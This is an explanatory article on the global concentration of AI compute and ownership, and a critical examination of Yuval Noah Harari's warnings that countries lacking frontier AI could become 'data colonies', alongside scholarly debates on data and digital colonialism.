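# Unequal Access to the Most Powerful AI and the Risk of Data Colonies in the Global South

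## Frontier AI and how few can build and run it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Such models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and those companies and their governments decide who may use them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others warn that countries without such systems could become "data colonies", formally independent countries that foreigners can control by holding their data. How well founded this warning is depends first on how few can build and run frontier models, and on what options everyone else has.

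"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that led the field two years ago works as well as ever, but it is no longer a frontier model because better ones exist. A country can therefore gain a good deal of AI capability and still fall further behind the leaders.

### Training, inference and weights

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them with an input. Training produces the weights. To train a language model, the developer starts with random weights and feeds in text. The model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and a procedure measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the predictions become very good. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding useful answers and solved problems.

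Much of the geography of AI follows from the different computing needs of training and inference. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The model's weights stay fixed, and the computer combines them with the user's words to produce a reply piece by piece. Each reply takes little computing power, and many smaller sites can share the work because the requests are separate.

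Building and running frontier AI both require compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Frontier projects require tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, and analysts now express the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents".

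Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run it, so most leading developers keep the weights to themselves and sell remote access. Users send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that its owner has bought or rented, and they receive only the answers. The owner can cut off access at any time. The alternative is hosting, where the user or the user's country runs the model on computers it controls. This requires a copy of the weights, which usually means using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Gomes (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, based on whether a model can be run and adapted locally "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider".

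### Three positions a country can be in

A country may have the chips, electricity and staff needed to build frontier models. If not, it may still be able to host models that others have trained, or it may only be able to use them remotely.

How much access a country can lose through a foreign decision depends on whether it builds AI models, hosts them or only uses them remotely. A country that builds its own models can lose its supply of new chips, but it keeps its models and the knowledge of how to make the next one. A country that hosts models built elsewhere on its own hardware keeps the weights it has already copied but depends on outsiders for newer models. A country with only remote access can lose the use of a model overnight.

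A small model can run on an ordinary office computer, but Gomes writes that most countries' data centres lack the right chips for very large ones. Users there must either run limited models on conventional servers or send their data to a foreign provider. Falling prices have made remote use very cheap, but this does not give a country the ability to train its own models. Gomes quotes a Stanford estimate that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

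### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) provided the first map of where AI chips are located. It surveyed the public cloud, in which companies rent out computers to any paying customer, and covered six leading providers, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Using the companies' websites and customer interfaces as of October 2023, it recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each "cloud region", a group of linked data centres near a named city. It also drew on interviews with ten experts.

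The census found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered chips suitable for AI: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in the rest of the world. The researchers then sorted countries by the age of their chips. The "Compute North" consists of the 17 countries that hosted Nvidia's A100 of 2020 or the newer H100, which are powerful enough for training. The "Compute South" consists of the 13 countries that had nothing better than the V100 of 2017, which suits inference. All remaining countries belong to the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in the public cloud. Customers could rent an H100 in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

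The labels only roughly match the usual division between Global North and Global South. India falls in the Compute North, Switzerland and Taiwan fall in the Compute South, and the Compute Desert includes Norway, Belgium and Qatar as well as all low-income countries.

American export controls, which require a government licence before certain technology goes abroad, explain why China had no H100 chips to rent, but not why Brazil had none. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees offered a commercial reason for the concentration of advanced chips. Developers lose little by sending a training job to a distant region, so cloud companies gather their best chips in a few places. Voice assistants work poorly with delays, so the companies spread older chips close to users. If that is right, the capacity to run models will spread around the world more readily than the capacity to train them.

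The method has weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. The interviewees expected American regions to be larger, so the true inequality was probably greater than the count suggests. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it ignored the nationality of the cloud companies. Most importantly, its list of members in each of the three categories is out of date. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for example, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as operating or having announced cloud regions in Indonesia. The categories themselves are still useful.

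### How concentrated is compute?

Later estimates are based on computing power rather than the number of sites. Epoch AI estimated from a dataset of large AI clusters that, in May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which were once important in high-performance computing, had marginal shares. The newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

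These estimates measure slightly different things, and the 2025 dataset covered only some 10 to 20% of world capacity. Still, their figures for the American share are within a few points of each other, which is reassuring given how different the methods are. The Chinese share is much less certain. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which charted the cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information comes out of the country. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China.

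Economists have a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One squares each participant's share of the market and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single monopolist gives 1, and a hundred equal participants give 0.01. With the shares of 2025,

0.75² + 0.15² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.585.

The remaining 10% is spread over many countries and would add at most 0.01 even if one country held all of it. Competition authorities write shares as percentages, which gives a scale up to 10,000 and a result of 5,850. US merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The reciprocal of 0.585 is about 1.7, so compute is as concentrated as it would be if 1.7 countries held equal shares of it. The October 2026 shares give a slightly lower value, 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.528.

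The comparison with merger law shows only how large the number is, because the guidelines concern companies that might raise prices after a merger, not countries.

### What the index misses

The index depends almost entirely on the leader's share. The American share alone supplies 96% of the 0.585, so uncertainty about China hardly moves the total. For the same reason, the index barely reflects changes in the countries at issue here. If an African state went from nothing to 1% of world compute, the change would matter a great deal to that country, but its own term in the sum would be only 0.0001.

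The more serious omission is ownership, because chips located in a country may belong to foreigners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

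| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | 0.585 |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022, as of October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | 0.528 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% | at least 0.507 |

Treating each company as a separate owner keeps the index at or below 0.25, because none has more than about a quarter of the total. There is real competition among the owners, but the five large ones all answer to the same government, so it seems right to count them together when asking whether a country depends on foreigners.

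Outside the United States, too, a data centre can be located in one country and controlled by a company from another. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They found 775 projects, built or planned, in 123 countries, and recorded who operates each one. American companies run 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value is 56%. Chinese companies run 5% by value, which is probably an underestimate, and companies from the host country run 11%.

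This initial estimate is rough. It uses money invested as a stand-in for computing power, its data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and no operator could be identified for 36% of the value. The legal point does not depend on the exact percentages. The state where a data centre stands can claim jurisdiction based on territory, and the state where the operator has its headquarters can claim it based on the company's nationality. Which claim prevails depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and treaties. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found the same mismatch along the whole chain from materials to finished services. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland occupy nine of the positions in its scheme, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam occupy one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. The paper adds that neither kind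 of connection is enough to establish government control.

A country on the map of AI compute may therefore not be a host in the strict sense. A bank in Jakarta that rents chips in a local Microsoft data centre keeps its data nearby and gets answers quickly, but Microsoft can still switch the service off.

### Who builds frontier models, and why so few others do

Few companies lead the development of frontier AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez's *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. It places Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates in a second tier. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models by country, found in August 2026 that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI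 and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so a developer can build frontier models without owning the chips. But these two developers have very large contracts, and most of their cloud providers are also American.

Money is the obvious obstacle for a newcomer. At their release price, 100,000 H100 chips cost $3.4 billion, not including buildings, electricity or engineers. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute allows better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. A company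 that also owns the cloud service and office software through which people reach the model has a further advantage, because customers who have adapted their data and routines to one supplier find it costly to leave.

A government with the money would still have to find the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them; three companies make most of the fast memory they use; and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. In 2026 chip production became a binding constraint even for American buyers, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), and new factories take years to build. No country has tried harder than China to build its own supply, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner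 Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that bought the same amount of compute every year would see its share of new capacity fall to 40% of the original level after one year and to 16% after two. It would also need to keep replacing its chips, because the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years.

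A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts of electricity before any cooling. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models data-centre returns and concludes that the time it takes to connect a site to the grid matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A country with cheap power is therefore at a disadvantage if its grid operator is slow. As for staff, Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, drawn by salaries and equipment that employers at home cannot match.

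Any given level of AI ability is, however, becoming cheaper to reach. A dollar buys about twice as much computation every two and a half years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), mainly through careful selection of its training data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that rivalled the leading American systems despite export controls on chips. These examples do not establish that the frontier itself is becoming cheaper to reach, since the richest developers can apply the same efficiency gains to far more hardware. DeepSeek also works in the country with the second-largest stock of compute in the world, so its success is weak evidence of what a laboratory in Peru or Ghana could do.

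### The "Global South" covers very different countries

The term "Global South" refers loosely to the mostly lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It is a political label, and an imprecise one for discussing access to AI. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority" for much the same regions, but they have to make an exception for China and note that India has significant AI capabilities of its own.

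Emerging economies differ in the AI chips they host. In the October 2023 census, India hosted chips fit for training, Brazil and Indonesia hosted only older ones, and Kenya had no cloud region from any of the six companies. Wealth does not guarantee that a country's cloud regions have AI chips. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in that census and no AI chips in any of them, even though the AI company G42 is based there.

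Countries also differ in whose companies they rely on. Richardson and colleagues could trace data-centre investment only to American operators in 26 countries, and only to Chinese operators in eight. The Chinese projects cluster in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Kenya had investment from both American and Chinese operators. Dependence on foreign AI may therefore leave some countries exposed to Washington and others to Beijing, while a country with suppliers from both has at least some room to choose.

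Africa controls less than 1% of world AI compute, according to an estimate that *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, repeats from another source. Internet access is a more basic problem than chips in Africa and in low-income countries, where most people are not online and so cannot use a frontier model even remotely. Okolo and Raji cite International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 27% of people use the internet in low-income countries and 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide.

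## Harari's argument about data colonies

Harari, best known for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, has warned of data colonies since 2019 in essays, speeches, interviews and a book. Across these texts he makes five claims, rather than a single argument, about where data goes, who can control a country's leaders, who profits, who can switch AI off, and who will shape human evolution. The claims rest on different premises, so evidence for one often has no bearing on the others, although people frequently treat them as one.

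### The texts from 2018 to 2026

The idea grew out of Harari's 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He argued that the most important asset was land in ancient times and machines in the modern era, and that it will be data in the twenty-first century. He worried mainly that a small elite would rule everyone else, at home as much as abroad. He next applied the idea to relations between countries in *Who Will Win the Race for AI?*, published in the Winter 2019 issue of *Foreign Policy*. There he warned of "data colonialism", in which a few powers mine data in many countries, process it mainly in an "imperial hub" and use it to exercise control throughout the world. Scholars also use the term more broadly, for taking data from people everywhere, including in rich countries.

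In January 2020 Harari took the argument to the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The Forum published the speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). He followed it with remarks to Nasscom, India's software industry association, in 2022. His most detailed version is in chapter 11 of *Nexus* (2024). In March 2025 he applied the argument to India in an interview with The Week, *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'*. The remote "kill switch" became prominent in his talk *The next 50 years* (2026). According to ZN.ua's *Цифрові імперії XXI століття*, he gave the talk at a gala for the fiftieth anniversary of the energy company EDP.

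Harari does not number his premises, and his argument depends on some that he does not state. Facts can settle the premises marked "empirical" in the lists below, though some depend on what happens in the future.

### Data flows to one or two hubs

1. AI improves with more data about human behaviour. (empirical)
2. Companies and governments in the United States and China collect most of the world's data. (empirical)
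3. Neither distance nor bulk prevents them from gathering the data, and the AI they build from it, in one place. (empirical)
4. The countries where the data originates will not stop the flow. (empirical, unstated)

Therefore, the world's data and its most powerful AI will end up in one or two countries.

*Nexus* illustrates the value of data with cat photographs. In an annual contest, programs competed to recognise images from ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures. The best program was right 75% of the time in 2011. AlexNet reached 85% in 2012, and by 2015 a Microsoft program scored 96%, slightly better than people. Technology companies had gathered such pictures from around the world without paying users or tax collectors. Harari adds that the same technology later helped Israeli soldiers recognise Palestinian faces and helped Iran enforce its headscarf laws.

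Harari supports the premise about distance by comparing three empires. Rome's main asset was farmland, and nobody could carry the wheat fields of Egypt or the olive groves of Iberia to Italy. An emperor who crushed a provincial revolt still had to appoint new landowners, who might also rebel. Eventually the emperors moved east to Constantinople, nearer the richest provinces. Britain could concentrate more of its assets because it kept its factories at home, but it could not move the oil wells of Kirkuk to Yorkshire or the rubber plantations of Malaya to Cornwall. Data, by contrast, can travel from Malaysia to San Francisco or Beijing at almost the speed of light.

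This comparison shows that an old obstacle to concentration has gone, but not that concentration will happen. Anything that travels easily to the hub can also leave it easily. Harari pointed out in 2018 that people can make as many copies of data as they want. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that sends its records abroad still has them, whereas Egypt no longer had the cotton it shipped to Britain. *Nexus* also notes that algorithms take up little space, which is true of a model's weights but also makes them easy to copy abroad. Data centres for training frontier models, by contrast, are enormous, and their concentration in the United States supports Harari's conclusion better than the speed of data does.

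The unstated premise already fails in some countries. *Nexus* itself reports that India banned TikTok, WeChat and many other Chinese apps in 2020, citing sovereignty and security, and that governments from Iran to Ethiopia have blocked American ones.

### Whoever holds the data can control a country's leaders

At Davos, Harari put the mechanism into a formula:

B × C × D = AHH!

Harari argues that biological knowledge (B) multiplied by computing power (C) and data (D) equals the ability to hack humans (AHH), which means understanding people well enough to predict and manipulate their feelings and decisions. The three factors have no units, so nobody can calculate anything with the formula, but it implies that the ability is zero if any factor is zero, and that an increase in one factor makes the other two more valuable. For example, a foreign power with a country's entire medical records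 could do little with them if it lacked the computers or the biological knowledge to interpret them. Harari uses the same reasoning to explain why the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack whole populations.

Earlier in the speech, Harari asked the audience to imagine that, in twenty years, somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the whole medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in their country. He asked, without answering, whether such a country would still be independent. In 2022, The Week reported, he said that it would be a data colony and that its conqueror would not need to send soldiers.

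1. A foreign company or government will hold intimate records of a country's politicians, judges, journalists and officers. (empirical)
2. With enough computing power and biological knowledge, the holder can use the records to blackmail these people or to manipulate them and the public. (empirical)
3. The holder will do so for political ends, or the possibility alone will make leaders comply. (empirical, unstated)
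4. A country whose leaders and voters foreigners can steer in this way is independent only in name. (conceptual)

Therefore, whoever holds the records can control the country without an army.

Blackmail and mass manipulation have different requirements. A foreign power can blackmail a minister with proof of a single bribe, which takes no knowledge of biology and hardly any computing power. Spies did this long before computers. The formula matters for manipulating an electorate, which requires data on millions of people and a reliable way of using it to change their behaviour.

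Harari's evidence for mass manipulation is thin. The 2019 essay cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used American voters' Facebook data, but doesn't estimate how many votes the firm changed. *Nexus* adds that Facebook and YouTube upended politics in Myanmar and Brazil. By Harari's account, however, the companies were pursuing profit, and a company that inflames a country's politics as a side effect of selling advertisements influences the country without controlling its government.

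It is also unclear when a country becomes a data colony. If holding the files is enough, a country could be a data colony even if nobody had ever used them, and observing its politics would never reveal it. If someone has to use the files, the claim is easier to test in principle, but successful blackmail leaves few public traces.

*Nexus* argues that this pressure could reach ordinary people as well as leaders. A dominant digital power could give both its own citizens and foreigners a "social credit" score based on their behaviour. A low score might prevent someone on another continent from getting a visa, a scholarship or a job. People might even rely on the score in dealings with their neighbours, much as people far from the United States pay one another in dollars.

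### Profits gather at the hub and work disappears elsewhere

The economic claim combines an argument about raw materials with one about automation. The first follows the pattern of colonial trade, in which Egypt exported cotton to Britain and imported fine textiles, and Malaya supplied rubber for the tyres of cars made in Coventry.

1. Poorer countries supply data that AI products need, and receive little or nothing for it. (empirical)
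2. Companies at the hub turn the data into products, sell these back and keep most of the profit. (empirical)

Therefore, trade in data and AI enriches the hub and leaves the suppliers of data poor.

Harari's 2019 essay adds that the countries supplying data could also bear the risk of collecting it. Companies that develop self-driving cars need to record mishaps on real roads, and they might be tempted to do so in countries with lax rules, where fatal accidents would attract less attention. Other companies could similarly collect medical data cheaply where privacy laws are weak and do the profitable research elsewhere.

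The argument about automation does not depend on data from poor countries at all:

1. Automation will make it cheaper to produce goods such as textiles and cars in rich countries than in poor ones. (empirical)
2. Displaced workers can move into new jobs only after expensive retraining. (empirical)
3. Rich countries can pay for retraining and poor ones cannot. (empirical)
4. The countries that gain will not compensate those that lose. (empirical)

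Therefore, poorer countries will lose work that they cannot replace.

Bangladesh is Harari's main example because, according to *Nexus*, textiles account for 84% of its export earnings. A garment worker in Dhaka can lose her job to a robot in Europe whether or not Bangladeshi data was used to develop the robot. Payment for data would give her government some revenue, but would not bring back the factory's customers.

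By late 2026 Harari had extended the claim to office work. K-News' *Харари* (2026), reporting on a talk in Prague, gives his example of a local lawyer who competes with a "digital lawyer" from Texas that knows all Czech and European law, replies at once and charges far less. It also contains his clearest statement of the premise about compensation, which is that politicians who speak of a universal basic income mean payments within their own country, and no government in Washington will send monthly cheques to laid-off textile workers in Bangladesh. The lawyer example extends the warning beyond the Global South, since the Czech Republic is a member of the European Union.

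The figures Harari cites are evidence of a widening gap between regions, not of the "economic ruin" that he says many parts of the world may face. *Nexus* cites a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and a projection that China and North America will take 70% of it. This leaves about $4.7 trillion for everyone else. Europe would get part of this sum, and the total could hide losses in individual countries, but the forecast still shows other regions gaining overall.

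### The hub can switch off the AI it exports

Harari's 2026 talk begins this argument with the nineteenth century. Belgium was very small, but once it had industrialised it could build a huge empire in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because people with spears could not resist machine guns. The example suggests that a technological lead matters more than size. In the 2025 interview, Harari had drawn a military lesson from the same period. He said that autonomous drones, ships and tanks would make existing armies obsolete, and that if India left AI to the Chinese and the Americans, they would dominate India within ten years. He was describing traditional conquest, which involves neither data nor remote control. Whether a lead in AI would give as much power as a lead in industry once did is a separate question.

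Harari argues that in 2026 AI exporters may be able to control their products after a sale, which earlier arms exporters could not do. When a Roman merchant sold steel swords to the Goths, the Goths could fight Roman soldiers with them, and the emperor could not make the swords stop working. If British merchants sold rifles to Afghan tribesmen who then turned them on a British army, Queen Victoria could not disable the rifles from London. Exported AI systems, however, can remain parts of a network that the exporter runs, and there may be "a kill switch in the imperial hub".

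1. Armies, industries and governments everywhere will come to depend on AI. (empirical)
2. Most countries will import it from the United States or China. (empirical)
3. The supplier can disable the AI from a distance after delivery. (empirical)
4. The importing country cannot replace it quickly. (empirical, unstated)
5. The supplier's government will shut it down, or threaten to, when the importing country displeases it. (empirical)

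Therefore, the supplier's government can force the importing country to obey.

The only real case in the talk is Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Some Ukrainian weapons and communications depended on it during the war with Russia. Harari mentions incidents in which access was restricted or cut off centrally, though he adds that the service did Ukraine immense good overall. The example is good evidence that a supplier can disable something an army relies on in the middle of a war, but weaker evidence for the rest of his argument, because Starlink is a communications network and Harari does not say who ordered the restrictions or why.

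Harari limits his claim about the kill switch to "certain network architectures". The maker of a model can disable it for a country that uses it through remote access. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is in the position of the Goths, because the maker cannot reach a model it has already delivered. The premise that AI can be disabled from a distance is therefore true of only some imported AI, and a country has some influence over which kind it uses.

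### Elites could shape human evolution

The most speculative claim appears in the 2019 essay:

1. AI and biotechnology together will make it possible to redesign human bodies, brains and minds. (empirical)
2. Elites in the United States and China will control these technologies. (empirical)
3. They will strengthen the traits they find useful, such as discipline and rote intelligence, and neglect others, such as spirituality. (empirical)
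4. Their choices will spread to the rest of humanity. (empirical, unstated)

Therefore, a few people in two countries could determine the course of evolution for everyone.

The last premise is the weak point. Harari does not explain how a genetic enhancement that parents buy in Shanghai would change children in Lagos. There are several conceivable ways, such as employers everywhere coming to demand enhanced workers, but each would need its own argument. In his Davos speech, Harari said more cautiously that governments, corporations and armies anywhere might enhance intelligence and discipline at the expense of compassion and artistic sensitivity. He called this a possibility and "not a prophecy". The claim has little to do with data colonies, and he does not repeat it in his later discussions of them.

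### From data to infrastructure

| Text | Data flows to hubs | Control of leaders | Profits and jobs | Remote shutdown | Human evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Policy, Winter 2019 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Davos speech, January 2020 | implied | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nasscom remarks, 2022 | yes | yes | profits only | no | no |
| *Nexus* on data colonialism, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | hinted | no |
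| Interview about India, March 2025 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| *The next 50 years*, 2026 | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Harari hints at the argument in *Nexus* with a single question, directly after the familiar one about politicians' secrets. He asks what happens when a country finds itself "utterly dependent on digital infrastructures and AI-powered systems" that it does not effectively control. Two years later, this question was central to his argument, which no longer included the politicians' secrets. His vocabulary had also changed. In Prague in October 2026, according to Impuls' *Člověk může být jako kuře. Nepochopí, proč jej AI usmrtí, varuje expert* (2026), he spoke of "AI empires" and of small states that might become their vassals.

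The loss of data and the loss of access to AI call for different defences. A country may keep every hospital and tax record within its borders, but its hospitals and tax offices could still stop working if they rely on a model that runs abroad and is shut off. A country that hosts its own models can still lose its citizens' private information to foreign phone apps. A price on data, one of the remedies Harari named in 2019, would at most address the loss of data, whereas another, AI that several countries built together, could also protect them from a shutdown.

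Harari's view of AI itself has changed too, which creates a problem for the argument. In 2018 he wrote that people should fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". As late as March 2025 he compared AI to a knife, which a person can use to commit murder or cut salad, although in the same interview he doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. By July 2026, in Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he was contrasting AI with a knife, saying that a knife is a tool and decides nothing, while AI is an agent that makes decisions and invents things. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), a conversation held in London that October, he said that there is no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

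If that is right, it applies to Washington and Beijing too. Blackmail with stolen data, remote shutdown and the redesign of humans by an elite all require that people at the hub still control the AI. The claims are compatible if they concern different stages of AI. At Davos Harari said that "far more primitive AI" than the rebellious robots of science fiction would be enough to upset the balance between countries. On this reading, a few governments could use AI to dominate the rest, but only for as long as they can control it.

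## What data colonialism means and whether the comparison holds

Writers who apply the idea of colonialism to digital technology disagree about who the colonised are. Harari uses "data colonialism" to mean something one country does to another. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, the communications scholars who did most to develop the term, argue that it happens inside rich countries as much as in poor ones. Michael Kwet, who has studied technology in South African schools, prefers the term "digital colonialism" and focuses mainly on who owns the software, the cables and the computers.

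### Life, infrastructure and countries

Couldry and Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), define data colonialism as "an emerging order for the appropriation of human life", in which companies continuously extract data from people's lives for profit. They define data more narrowly than information. A shopping list typed into Google's Keep app counts as data, unlike the same list on a scrap of paper, because it enters a system that a company built to collect such things and profit from them. A single list is worthless until the company combines it with many others, so the company must first get people to make their lists on its app.

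One of their examples is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who had fainting spells, learned she was not drinking enough water, and started using an app that reminds people to drink and lets them share their achievements. By this definition, she is as much a subject of data colonialism as a market trader in Accra. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, add that the consequences are worst where data extraction overlaps with the legacy of older colonialism, but the definition does not require a colonial past.

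Other researchers had proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) reject that reading and say the term names "an actual reality". They argue that the seizure of land and labour from about 1500 supplied the resources that later made industrial capitalism possible, and that the seizure of data is preparing a further stage of capitalism that nobody can yet describe.

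In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the world for the benefit of an elite, and a way of thinking that justifies it. As evidence, they cite the use of writers', musicians' and film-makers' work to train language models, and the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes. This idea is broader than the one in their 2019 book, which concerned data that companies create by recording daily life, such as how often a person drinks water. It also covers finished works, such as novels, that already had owners.

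Kwet's version starts from ownership. *Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019), a case study of South Africa, attributes the power of American companies to their control of software, hardware and network connections. Kwet's later essay for the Transnational Institute, also titled *Digital colonialism*, defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Free software shows how ownership leads to dependence. Its licences let anyone study, change and share a program, so a ministry that runs one on its own machines controls it. If the program moves to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the ministry can no longer change what it is using. The cloud company also collects data and uses it to improve its services, which attracts more users, who supply more data.

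A country that stores its records at home, but in Microsoft's software, can therefore still be a digital colony in Kwet's sense. Kwet also thinks the United States is really the only coloniser, citing figures that give American companies 76% of profits in software and IT services and Chinese companies 10%. Couldry and Mejias object that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa, and that what he describes may be no more than "surveillance capitalism" in places with a colonial past. Kwet's definition is still the most useful of the three for determining which countries depend on foreigners, because anyone can check who owns a data centre.

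### Calling poor countries "data rich"

Officials and companies often describe poorer countries as "data rich", meaning data could be their way into the AI economy. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, objected to the phrase in an interview published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, ahead of India's AI summit in February 2026. A country without capital looks for something that would make it indispensable, she says, and the easiest things to offer are its people, minerals and data. Hao sympathises, since colonial rule is one reason such countries have little else to offer. But a government that hands over its data strengthens the companies and countries it will have to bargain with later.

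She quotes Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. They say that outsiders took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that technology companies are now trying to take Māori data and sell it back as a service.

Hao's objection would hold even if the data were very valuable. The phrase may also be false, because a country can have a very large population but very little text, and language models learn mostly from text.

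### Force, consent, territory and loss

Historical colonialism relied on force. *Colonialismo de datos* (Couldry and Mejías, 2026), a book extract in Spanish, describes how advisers to King Lobengula, who ruled the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, distrusted the telegraph wires that Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company was putting up. The company declared war in 1893, using the theft of copper wire as one of its pretexts, and the telegraph helped it move troops. By 1930, about half the country, nearly 200,000 square kilometres, had passed to European immigrants, who were 5% of the population.

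Data companies do not use such violence, and Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a lesser role. They reply that colonisers always used several methods, including law and science, and that the dispossession matters more than the method. This is partly fair, but force also meant that the Ndebele could not refuse. India could ban TikTok in 2020 without fear of invasion. Whether a country can refuse without serious harm seems a better test than whether violence is used, and economic pressure alone could make refusal that harmful.

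On consent, Couldry and Mejias compare an app's terms and conditions with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to indigenous people who did not understand it. It offered them a choice between submission and enslavement. In *Digital Bandung*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian points out that people could hardly overlook colonial rule, whereas most users notice the harvesting of their data only when someone else reveals it. Users also get pleasure and convenience in return. The penalty for refusing is also much smaller, since someone who declines an app's terms usually loses only the app.

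The comparison is closer where people cannot easily decline. As Kwet notes, poor children in the Global South often depend on a government or company for a free device, so other people choose their software. In South Africa, Microsoft proposed that the education department collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", starting at school and continuing into adulthood for those who kept their accounts.

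The comparison is weakest on territory. In *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), Couldry calls data colonialism a "landgrab" but immediately explains that he does not mean a literal grab of land. AI data centres do occupy land, but most of them are in the United States, so most of that burden does not fall on the Global South. Mining fits the old colonial pattern much better. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies more than 70% of the world's cobalt, according to Kwet, but that is trade in a mineral rather than data.

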